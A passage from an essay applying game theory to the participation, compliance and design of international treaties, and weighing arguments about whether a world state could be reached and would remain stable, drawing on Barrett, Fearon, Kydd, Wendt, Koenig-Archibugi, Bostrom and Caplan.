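Four is the only size at which a working treaty is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. If one of five left, the remaining four would carry on, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 1.5 to 4. In every larger treaty a leaver also gains 2.5, since it saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of its own cut. (Treaties with one or two members technically pass as well, because one signature more or less changes nothing. The test doesn't explain how four states would ever get together.)

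The total number of states does not affect this result. A treaty of four achieves 40% of the possible gain in a world of ten states, but only 4% in a world of a hundred. Barrett likewise concludes from both of his models that when many countries share the resource, agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

In this example, membership is widest when the treaty achieves least. If a cut cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would have to join before the treaty was worth anything. The treaty would collapse if any state left, but each would gain only 0.5 from it. If a cut cost 1.5, universal cuts would give every state 8.5, but a stable treaty would have only two members. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how much a treaty changes. Finus (2004) surveys this kind of model in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*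 and judges that most actual agreements on cross-border pollution are third-best solutions at best.

Whether a treaty lasts depends heavily on how the remaining members react when one leaves. The table assumes that they keep cutting if it still pays them to. If they all stopped as soon as anyone left, a state that left would get 0 from a treaty of any size, so all ten states would stay. Chander and Tulkens (2005), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement*, contrast internal and external stability with coalitional stability, which concerns whether a group of members could do better by leaving together. They are also sceptical of Barrett's later attempt to define self-enforcement precisely. Some doubt is reasonable, because the idea of self-enforcement alone doesn't settle how others would respond to a departure. But a threat to dissolve the treaty would be hard to believe, because the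 nine remaining members would each have to give up 5.5 to punish the one that left.

The limit of four also assumes a single treaty. If four outsiders made another treaty, each of them would gain 0.5 by the same reasoning, and a hundred states could all cut emissions under twenty-five treaties. This result requires every extra cut to be worth as much as the one before, which is unlikely in practice. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* concludes more modestly that breaking up the UN into smaller blocs would not help, but negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would. It also finds that emissions would still fall if those talks split into two or three competing treaties.

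Negotiators can also try to change the payoffs. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) finds that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. Suppose each treaty member refuses some trade with outsiders. Each refusal costs an outsider 0.4 and, implausibly, costs the member nothing. A state that left a treaty of ten would save 2.5 but lose 3.6 in trade with the nine remaining members, so it would stay.

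This version of the treaty is stable in Rawls's sense. It would recover if one or two states left, because they would want to come back and nobody else would want to follow them. If three left, the treaty could go either way, because outsiders would want to join and members would want to leave. If four left at once, others would keep leaving until only four members remained.

### Would a member gain by cheating?

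The participation test assumes that members do what they have signed up to do. The standard model of whether they would is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied than if both cheated. According to a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), no self-enforcing agreement can survive in this game. That holds if the parties play only once, but if they expect to meet again, a party that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later.

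The calculation needs five quantities:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a party gets in each period in which it cheats while the other complies.
- *R*, the reward, is what it gets in each period in which both comply.
- *P*, the punishment, is what it gets in each period after cooperation has broken down.
- *d*, the discount factor, is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.
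- *L*, the detection lag, is the number of periods for which a party can cheat before the other finds out and responds.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − d). A party that cheats gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good if

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven. The other party must therefore detect cheating within six periods. The limit changes a good deal with the assumptions:

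| Case | Longest lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| Base case | 6 periods |
| Parties care more about the future (d = 0.95) | 13 periods |
| Parties care less about the future (d = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Cheating pays more (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| Breakdown hurts more (P = −5) | 15 periods |

Sometimes a cheater can gain such a lasting advantage that it ends up no worse off after detection than if it had complied. For that party, *P* is at least as high as *R*, so the right-hand side is 1 or more, and even detection after a single period comes too late to deter cheating.

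Real inspectors don't find cheating on a fixed schedule. If they instead have the same chance of catching a cheater in every period, a chance of one in nine is enough to deter cheating in the base case. A cheater would then go uncaught for nine periods on average, which is longer than the six-period limit. The lower chance is still enough because some cheaters would lose everything almost at once, and early losses weigh more heavily than late ones.

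The formula also assumes that a single offence ends cooperation for good. This helps deter cheating, but an honest mistake or a false accusation would also end the agreement. Compliance would be an equilibrium but not a stable one, because nothing would bring the parties back to it. They could instead suspend cooperation temporarily. In the base case, the suspension has to last two periods to deter cheating if detection takes one period, five if it takes three, and 21 if it takes six. Faster detection allows shorter suspensions, so the agreement can recover more quickly from its members' errors.

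Members may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment. Once cooperation has broken down, both parties get 1 when they could be getting 3, so both have a reason to forget the offence and start again. A party that foresees this won't be afraid to cheat. Barrett's repeated game therefore requires the agreement to be *renegotiation-proof*, which roughly means that the injured parties would not prefer to call off the punishment. This excludes many threats that seem effective, and helps explain why the repeated game gives no more hope for large groups than the participation model does.

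### What the incentive tests leave out

Both tests hold the payoffs constant, but technology and shifts in power can change them. If the cost of a pollution cut fell from 3.5 to 2.5, three states would be enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so a member of the four-state treaty could gain by leaving. Cheaper technology would shrink the treaty, at least until the cost fell below 1 and every state cut pollution without a treaty. A rising power may also lose less from a breakdown. In the compliance example, if its payoff after a breakdown rose from 1 to 2.5, the longest lag at which it would still comply would fall from six periods to two.

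Modellers can account for some technological change. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses both participation and compliance in a game in which countries emit and invest in green technology over time. But modellers can't specify the payoffs from inventions nobody has thought of, and several of these will probably appear during the life of a treaty meant to last for generations.

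The tests also treat each state as a single player with settled aims. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. Such politicians can use a treaty to commit future governments. In this model, more states sign than when preferences are consistent over time, especially if politics is unstable and polarized and cross-border effects are limited.

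The same instability could make the signatories less reliable. Suppose a government cares only about its time in office and has a 75% chance of staying in power each period. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and in the base case it would cheat unless cheating were detected after a single period. Polarized politics might therefore bring more states into a treaty while making each more likely to break it.

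An agreement can pass both tests and still stop serving its purpose. Fishing states, for example, may all keep to quotas that scientists set thirty years ago, when the stock was much larger. Rawls wants a society to remain just, and he expects its particular institutions to change as circumstances do. The members of a treaty may instead let its rules become outdated, since they have little reason to leave an agreement that no longer constrains them much. The risk depends on who can revise the rules and whether the states that would lose from a revision can block it.

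Finally, the models assume that members always want the same things. If Rawls is right about moral learning, years of compliance can change what they want, and the change need not be large to make an institution stable. In the pollution example, no state gains more than 2.5 by leaving, so a treaty of all hundred states would be stable if every state came to value keeping its word at 3.

Rawls thinks people become attached to an arrangement when they see that others mean to treat them well in return, and he doubts that people who lose out for the sake of a larger total will become attached to it. In the four-state treaty, each member gets 0.5 while each outsider gets 4, so the members seem more likely to become resentful than loyal. A designer who hopes that norms will eventually hold an institution together therefore has a reason to share its burdens more evenly from the start.

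## How the two tests come apart and trade off

An agreement can fail to start even if it would benefit every party and last once started. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing, for example over a new weapon. Each figure below is the payoff to the state that chooses the row.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

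If both states restrain themselves, one that starts racing cuts its own payoff from 4 to 3, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without inspectors or penalties. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that stopped alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint would therefore last if the states reached it, but neither can reach it by acting alone.

Both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, so only doubt about the other would lead either one to race. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint gives it 4*p* on average and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. It should restrain only if *p* is at least 2/3, so two states that each put the chance at 60% will both race.

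In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argues that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The game suggests one reason. The threshold is 2/3 both before and after the states begin to cooperate, but once they have begun, each can predict the other's behavior from its record instead of guessing. Keohane also points to the effort of building a regime. Members have already negotiated the existing one and set up its channels of information, and would have to do both again for a replacement, so they may keep a regime that they would not found today.

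### Ways across

A promise may not be enough to raise *p*. A state that intends to race gets 3 if the other restrains and only 2 if the other also races, so it too has reason to promise restraint. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looks instead at costly signals, sacrifices that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

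A sacrifice doesn't make a signal convincing if an exploitative state would make the same sacrifice. Suppose an exploitative state would get 5 from racing alone, instead of 3. Gaining the other state's trust then raises its payoff from 2 to 5, while an honest state's payoff rises only from 2 to 4. If both would lose the same amount by sending a signal, the exploiter has more reason to send it. Scrapping equipment that is useful mainly for a surprise attack is a better signal, because a state with no plans to attack loses little by it. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

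Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on laboratory players in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*. (A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.) They found strong support that the effects ran in the predicted direction, with a reservation about how often the players cooperated. The players risked far less than governments do, so the experiment is better evidence that signals work than of how large a signal a government would need.

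A state might also restrain itself first, which is much less risky if it can reverse the decision. Suppose it restrains itself for one period, after which the other state either joins it permanently or doesn't, in which case both race again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first state loses 2 now and receives later gains worth 18 if the attempt succeeds, so a one-in-nine chance of success is enough to justify trying. But if restraining alone would leave it permanently behind, with a payoff of 0 in every later period, the chance must be at least five in nine.

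A leader, or hegemon if it dominates the others, can survive a failed first move more easily than weaker states can, and it can also insure them. If an outside power promises to pay 1 to any state left restraining alone, the threshold in the game falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and a promise of 2 removes it. If the promise works, the power never has to pay. American dominance helped to create the economic regimes that followed the Second World War, and Keohane argues that cooperation could continue as that dominance faded. This is more likely where the leader paid only to get the regime started. If it also pays members to keep complying, the regime's stability depends on the leader's budget.

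Negotiators can get a similar result more easily with an entry-into-force clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. In the two-state game, a state that ratifies alone keeps racing and still gets a payoff of 2, so it risks nothing by ratifying. It still has to trust the other state to comply once the treaty is in force, since a state that intended to race would ratify too.

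With more states, the clause can keep a treaty from starting at a size where members would leave. In the previous section's pollution treaty with trade penalties, a group of six would shrink to four, but a group of eight or more would hold. If the treaty takes effect only when eight states have joined, it never has to operate at the unstable sizes. Without the trade penalties, a threshold of ten might still persuade all ten states to ratify, provided each believed that the others would not go ahead without it. But once the treaty took effect, each would still gain by leaving. A high threshold also gives each necessary state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

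Crises can change the payoffs. If a near-disaster lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. States that begin to restrain in response have no reason to stop when the alarm fades, because continued mutual restraint still yields 4 and abandoning it still yields 3. A temporary shock can therefore create a lasting institution. But a crisis may also make states more suspicious of each other, in which case *p* may fall further than the threshold does. Reformers can't count on a crisis arriving or having the right effect, but they can follow Wright's advice and have a design ready.

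### Why lasting terms are harder to agree on

The game contains only one form of restraint, but real negotiators can write an agreement in many ways and disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that two-by-two games represent bargaining badly, and proposes a model with two phases. First, each of two states holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, with a delay before either can detect cheating.

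In the second phase, patience helps to deter cheating, as in the previous section, but in the first it can do harm. A patient state gains more from better terms, because it gives more weight to the years in which it will enjoy them, and it also minds waiting less. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here *r* is the rate at which the states discount future payoffs. The deal divides a benefit of 1 a year, and x − y is the difference between a state's better and worse deals. The two states lose c₁ and c₂ each year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, each state loses 5 a year and *r* is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time.

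The table extends the example to other discount rates. The last column uses Fearon's condition for enforcement, with the added assumption that a cheater gains 20 a year until the other side responds.

| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection lag at which the state with the worse deal would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
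| 5% | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 11.2 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures, so the states best able to keep an agreement may take longest to reach one. These delays occur in the least efficient equilibrium, and states settle sooner in other equilibria.

The result also depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can divide the benefit in any proportion and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. When they don't know each other's costs, holding out may be the only convincing way for a state to show that it can do without a deal, and long delays become possible again. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer in general, and he has shown only that patience can obstruct an agreement.

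Fearon offers examples but no systematic test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. John Foster Dulles, then US Secretary of State, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as a clear case of a government bearing the costs of an arms race in the hope of better terms later.

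He can't measure governments' discount rates directly, so he uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. Territorial disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would last a very long time, often drag on, while governments frequently reach short-term agreements on matters such as currency intervention. This fits the theory, but the cases differ in other ways. A faction that disarms at the end of a civil war may be unable to retaliate if the other side breaks its word, and that risk could prolong the war whatever the discount rate.

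Fearon also warns of a selection effect. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so scholars who study negotiations mostly see cases where enforcement looked manageable. The same effect limits what scholars can infer from Keohane's claim. If states mainly create the regimes they expect to keep, the durability of existing regimes is weak evidence of how long the rejected proposals would have lasted.

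### Expiry dates and exits

Putting an end date on an agreement can make the bargaining less fierce. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will be available for a shorter time. At a discount rate of 2%, an advantage of 1 a year is worth 50 if it lasts forever but only about 9 if it ends after ten years. This works only if the terms reopen, because states that expect the first deal to become the starting point for the second will fight over it as though it were permanent. A fixed term also weakens enforcement towards the end, when members have less future cooperation to lose.

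A right to withdraw likewise makes a treaty easier to join but loosens the commitment, a trade-off that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau discuss in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Suppose each of two states will either gain 2 a year from a treaty, with probability 0.7, or lose 5 a year, with probability 0.3. Each learns which outcome it has only after the first year. If neither can ever leave, each expects to lose 0.1 a year and refuses to join. If both can leave freely, both have reason to join, but the chance that both stay after the first year is only 0.49 if their outcomes are independent.

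Since the alternative was no treaty, a 49% chance of a lasting one may be well worth having. It is less attractive if members have to make irreversible sacrifices in the first year, such as dismantling a factory. A notice period for withdrawal helps because it gives the remaining members time to prepare. But a state that fears the treaty will turn out badly has to consider those extra months of losses when deciding whether to join.

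States may want other kinds of flexibility for the same reason. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* treats flexibility as the most important feature of the international climate regime and examines how far uncertainty explains it.

### Shallow agreements

Negotiators can also make a treaty easier to reach by asking less of its members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure the *depth* of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to what they call the managerial school, which had observed that states generally comply with their treaties and that enforcement plays little part in this. In its view, most violations come from ambiguous wording or a lack of administrative capacity, so states should treat them as problems to solve together.

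Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is high but doubt the explanation given for it. A school orchestra that rehearses less can avoid making more mistakes by choosing easier music. Similarly, states may comply without enforcement because they choose treaties that require little of them.

In one model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, but even a threat to end cooperation forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. A good record of compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore weak evidence that the same states would comply with a deep one.

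American arms control agreements since 1945 mostly fit this account because they required modest changes and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that some agreements around the end of the Cold War made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement, but they question whether those cuts reflect cooperation, since the Soviet political system was disappearing. They find better support in trade, where governments gave the World Trade Organization stronger powers to settle disputes as they lowered more barriers.

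Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This strong association is hard to reconcile with the view that enforcement is irrelevant. But it can't show that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, because governments choose depth and enforcement together. Governments that already cared a lot about a problem may have been more willing to accept both demanding targets and penalties.

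### Whether to start small

If shallow agreements are easier to reach, reformers could begin with one and deepen it later. Some theorists, whom Downs calls transformationalists, favour regimes that rely on deliberation and shared information rather than coercion, because they think coercion discourages states from joining. They expect members to cooperate more deeply over time. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) has some common ground with this view. It contrasts comprehensive international regimes with a newer kind of governance that has open participation and continually revised rules.

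Others prefer to hold out for a full design. They may fear that a weak institution will satisfy public demand for action or give its early members a veto over anything stronger. Keohane's observation about maintenance also applies to weak regimes, and a bad one may survive because it is hard to replace.

Suppose a full institution is worth 2 per period and a shallow one 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9. Reformers who hold out have a 10% chance in each period of getting the full institution, so holding out is worth about 9.5. Starting small is worth about 12.1 if reformers still have a 10% chance each period of deepening the shallow version, but 5 if it can never deepen. The two strategies are equally good when starting small cuts the chance of getting the full institution from 10% to a little under 5% per period.

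So whether the first step makes the next one easier matters more than whether it is too weak. In the two-state game, a modest agreement could raise *p* by giving each side a record of the other's conduct. But data that Downs collected on 21 environmental agreements cast doubt on the idea that regimes reliably deepen. Many environmental institutions were still young when he wrote, so some may have deepened later. His data also don't show that starting small makes a strong treaty less likely.

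*The Limits of Design for Cosmopolitan Democracy* criticizes advocates of democratic institutions above the state for generally neglecting how such a scheme could arise. This is also a problem for reformers who reject every partial step and hold out for the full scheme. They still have to explain who would adopt it, and why those actors would do so later if they won't now.

A possible compromise is to start with few members instead of weak rules. Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that won't need to break the rules often, so that members can agree on deeper commitments and enforce them. They leave open whether states have to choose between deep commitments and wide membership. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal contrast the World Health Organization, which seeks very wide membership, with the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, which deliberately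 restricts it. But a small group is of limited use where one outsider could undo what the members achieve.

Starting small also requires the right order of steps, because a half-built institution can be less stable than either no institution or a complete one. An example uses the compliance formula from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 1 after a breakdown. A shallow treaty gives each party a payoff of 1.5, or 1.7 while it cheats undetected. For a deep treaty, these payoffs are 3 and 5. Detecting cheating takes eight periods without inspectors and two with them.

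| Stage | Longest lag that deters cheating | Actual lag | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow limits, no inspectors | 11 periods | 8 periods | Yes |
| Deep limits, no inspectors | 6 periods | 8 periods | No |
| Shallow limits, inspectors | 11 periods | 2 periods | Yes |
| Deep limits, inspectors | 6 periods | 2 periods | Yes |

If the parties deepen the limits first, each would gain by cheating until inspectors arrive, and the treaty may collapse before then. If they bring in inspectors first, the treaty is stable at every stage. Governments may resist this order because inspection is intrusive and a shallow treaty can work without it. Negotiators could write both steps into one treaty and let the deeper limits take effect only after inspectors have worked in every member state for an agreed period.

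## A world state under both tests

A world state needs an authority strong enough to enforce its laws on every member, so reformers can't make it easier to achieve by dropping enforcement, as they can with a treaty. Immanuel Kant thought that reason demanded a "world republic", but he settled for a voluntary league of free states without coercive power. Scholars still debate why. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, suggests that two concerns in Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) were at least part of the reason: a world state would be hard to reach because states "do not at all want this", and it might not last because it could become a "soulless despotism" and eventually lapse into anarchy.

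According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government expands. But his warning about despotism concerns a universal monarchy, which one power creates by overruling all the others. A republic that states had joined freely might not share that monarchy's faults, so Kant's objection depends partly on how a world state is formed.

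Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already separated the two questions in 1756, in discussing the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a federation of European princes. If the federation existed for a single day, he wrote, it would "last forever", because experience would convince everyone of its benefits. But he thought the princes would never agree to it, and that the revolution needed to impose it might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

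Later critics have mostly taken up Kant's worry about stability. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", and the philosopher Hannah Arendt feared "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls follows Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose peoples keep trying to break free. Koenig-Archibugi complains that Rawls and others dismissed the idea by citing Kant without looking at evidence.

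A world state could fail through tyranny or civil war, and preventing one may make the other more likely. Kant remarked that in a world republic no single state would have enough forces to fight the whole. That would discourage rebellion, but also leave member states with little defence if a tyrant took over the central government.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argues that states will end up with a world state. Thomas Hobbes had given a reason to think that they would never feel much need for a common ruler. Individuals accept a sovereign because life without one is miserable, but independent states protect their subjects' livelihoods, so people suffer less from the lack of a sovereign above states.

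Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. National governments and even national armies could remain, as long as some common structure could order them to act against a threat. He sees two forces pushing towards a world state. People and groups struggle for recognition as equals. And because no authority stands above states, they develop ever more destructive weapons, which makes it more dangerous to deny recognition to anyone who might fight for it.

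| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last, in Wendt's account |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits; each may conquer the others | Constant danger gives states a reason to recognize one another |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited wars are still allowed | Wars grow more destructive and deny recognition to the people they kill |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressive |
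| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | Each state can still refuse to help, or leave |
| World state | A common authority that they can't leave | Wendt thinks it would last |

Wendt allows for setbacks. He claims that the world can't settle permanently at any of the first four stages, so it will keep moving until it reaches the fifth, and he guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. His argument that a world state can be reached therefore depends on a world state being stable, because if it could collapse back into separate states, the process would have no final stage.

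Wendt's argument also requires a world state to be the only possible final stage, but a catastrophe that destroyed civilization would be final too. If each century carries a 5% chance of forming a permanent world state and a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, the world state has about an 83% chance of coming first. If the two risks are equally likely, that falls to 50%. The destructive weapons that drive Wendt's process also raise the chance of catastrophe.

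In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) objects that the theory leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt had argued earlier that the lack of a world government has no fixed consequences, because states decide how to treat one another. If so, the leaders of a great power could decide to stop at collective security and keep their right to leave. Wendt's reply to this kind of objection is that a great power will find it harder to hold out as weaker states gain the means to hurt it.

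That may be true, but fear of nuclear war could also keep the great powers from fighting without any of them giving up sovereignty. In that case more destructive weapons would make a world of separate states more stable. Wendt has identified a real pressure towards larger political units, but his argument falls far short of showing that a world state is inevitable.

### Whether governments and citizens would agree

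Koenig-Archibugi makes the more modest claim that a world state is achievable. His "universal republic" is a democratic federal state that can make binding rules, enforce them and collect taxes, while leaving most decisions to national and local governments. It must be open on equal terms to any population that wants to join and that chooses its representatives in free elections. It doesn't need to include everyone at first, but it needs enough members to protect its citizens from outsiders.

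Koenig-Archibugi rules out conquest as a route in *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, his summary of the book for Democracy Without Borders. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the world has 27 million active-duty soldiers and paramilitaries, so resistance would be insurmountable. Governments would have to pool their sovereignty voluntarily, as the founders of the United States, Australia and the European Union did. He says this requires favourable opportunities to arise across the world at the same time, which he admits is unlikely.

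The requirement is easier to meet if governments can join one by one. Suppose a union needs three large powers, and each has a government that favours joining in one year out of ten, at random. All three would favour joining in the same year only about once in a thousand years. If each could join in its first favourable year and then stayed in, the last would join after about 18 years on average. But the early members would have to remain in a union still too small to do its job, and, as with the pollution treaty, they may do better by leaving.

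A world state has more public support than its critics tend to assume. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in seventeen countries and found majorities for a democratic world government in every country except the United States. American refusal alone, however, might be enough to prevent a world state. Koenig-Archibugi concedes that people who approve of the idea in a survey may not vote for it, and may change their minds once they have considered what it involves.

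The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*, Hans Leander, a board member of the group's Swedish branch, points out that support is much lower when a question mentions giving up national independence or sovereignty than when it says that individual nations can't solve problems alone. In a campaign over a real constitution, voters would hear both descriptions, and opponents would certainly bring up the loss of sovereignty. The surveys are good evidence against the claim that most people reject world government on principle, but weak evidence of how they would vote.

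To assess governments, Koenig-Archibugi analyses the texts, design and funding of international organizations. He argues that states have already transferred a good deal of legal authority to these organizations, and that a critical mass of states would probably succeed in empowering a universal republic if they tried. This is Brennan and Southwood's conditional test, and it has the same weakness here as in Gilabert's spider example. It assumes that governments try, and getting them to try may be the main obstacle.

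The transfers of authority so far also fall short of creating a state. Koenig-Archibugi himself observes that governments still choose whether to take part in enforcing international law, and that most existing supranational authority isn't democratic. When the United Nations was founded, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen objected that the veto put five members of its Security Council above the law. In 1944 he had suggested a gradual path, starting with international courts, then adding a central executive and police, and perhaps later a world administration under a world parliament. States have since created many international courts, but they have rarely let anyone else command the force needed to enforce the courts' rulings.

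Koenig-Archibugi also uses data on countries to estimate how democratic a hypothetical world state would be, given the world's present economic, social and cultural conditions. This tests whether those conditions are hostile to democracy in general. It is weaker evidence on whether a democratic world state would ever form, because the conditions that sustain democracies don't necessarily create them. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* reports that transitions to democracy are unrelated to a country's level of economic development.

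Koenig-Archibugi wants to show that a universal republic is "deliberation-worthy", in Southwood's phrase, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He therefore has to refute only the claim that it is impossible, and his evidence is good enough for that. On the scalar test, the present chance still looks very low, because so many governments would have to accept losing power at roughly the same time.

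### How long a world democracy might last

Koenig-Archibugi tests stability more directly than anyone before him. Strictly, he tests viability in roughly Wright's sense, since the world state has to stay democratic as well as survive. Critics say the world is too diverse and unequal for a world state to remain democratic, so he looks at how democracies have fared in diverse and unequal countries.

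He first builds a statistical model of how long democracies survive, using 120 years of data on most of the world's countries and a wide range of geographical, economic, cultural and social variables. With so many variables, an ordinary model could fit accidents of the past and predict badly. He uses a machine-learning method called the lasso, which chooses a weight *b* for each variable so as to minimize

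prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₘ|).

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a variable improves the predictions by less than its weight would add to the penalty, the lasso gives it a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the model. So the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance, for example, whether religious diversity matters more than income.

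He then describes an imaginary country whose values on all these variables are those of the whole world, and uses the model to estimate how long democracy would survive there. He starts with the variables that have the most complete data, then adds others that critics have emphasized. In his Democracy Without Borders summary, he reports that a world state's chance of remaining democratic in the long run is "rather high", similar to the average for all countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

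This is a serious answer to Kant's heirs, because it shows that the world's diversity and inequality don't doom a democracy by the standards of past experience. But the average democracy is a modest standard, since many of the countries in the sample lost theirs. A democracy with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has only a 37% chance of surviving for a century, and one with a 2% chance has a 13% chance of doing so. (These rates are illustrations and don't come from the book.)

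It is also uncertain how far results from countries apply to the whole world. No country has ever had the world's population, so applying the model to a world state assumes that patterns among smaller societies continue at a much larger scale. Nearly all the democracies in the data governed people who already thought of themselves, at least to some extent, as one nation. The 120 years of data are also unusual, because almost all states were dictatorships until the last two centuries. If industrial economies favoured democracy because rulers needed educated workers, widespread automation could weaken the pattern the model has learned.

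A harder problem is that every country in the data had other countries around it, so the lasso can't estimate the overall effect of having none. A world state would be safe from invasion, and its leaders could not use a foreign threat to justify emergency powers. But it would also have no democratic neighbours to shelter exiles, support an opposition or provide an example of a better government.

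Governments could most easily found the universal republic with only some of the world's states, but Koenig-Archibugi simulated whether a republic that included all of them would survive. The simulation therefore describes the wrong population for the early republic. A first group of rich democracies might be more stable than the world as a whole, but wars or trade disputes with states outside the republic might make it less stable.

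A world state could also break up while its regions remained democratic. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, discusses secession as a problem for a world state meant mainly to remove the threat of nuclear war. If a region left and built nuclear weapons, the threat would return even if the region held free elections, so a model of democratic survival doesn't measure this risk. A world state could reduce the risk by keeping overwhelming force at the centre, but that would make any later tyranny much harder to remove.

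### When stability is the danger

Kant expected a despotic world state to fall apart eventually, and Wendt thinks it would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. If they are wrong and such a state could last, even a small risk of tyranny each year becomes very serious. The table shows the share of time a world state would be a democracy in the long run if democracy had a 1% chance of breaking down each year.

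| Chance each year that a tyranny gives way to democracy | Share of time as a democracy |
|---|---|
| 4% | 80% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

The democracy is equally durable in every row. What changes is the durability of the tyranny, which a simulation of democratic survival leaves out.

In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The definition already includes a high degree of stability, so a world state that its members could easily break up would not count.

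Bostrom points out that a singleton could prevent wars and arms races and solve coordination problems that separate states fail to solve. It could also make bad aims permanent. Whether its stability is good therefore depends almost entirely on what it does with its power and whether anyone can correct it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), asks why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes did not last longer. He thinks ordinary subjects had little chance of overthrowing them. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died and later leaders lost faith in the system. Rulers could also see that freer countries were richer and stronger, which gave them a reason to reform.

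A totalitarian world state would face no foreign armies and no richer rivals. Caplan adds that better surveillance could expose disloyal officials before they rose to the top, and that life extension could postpone the succession of leaders. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate would be 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and 0.1% if the number didn't fall.

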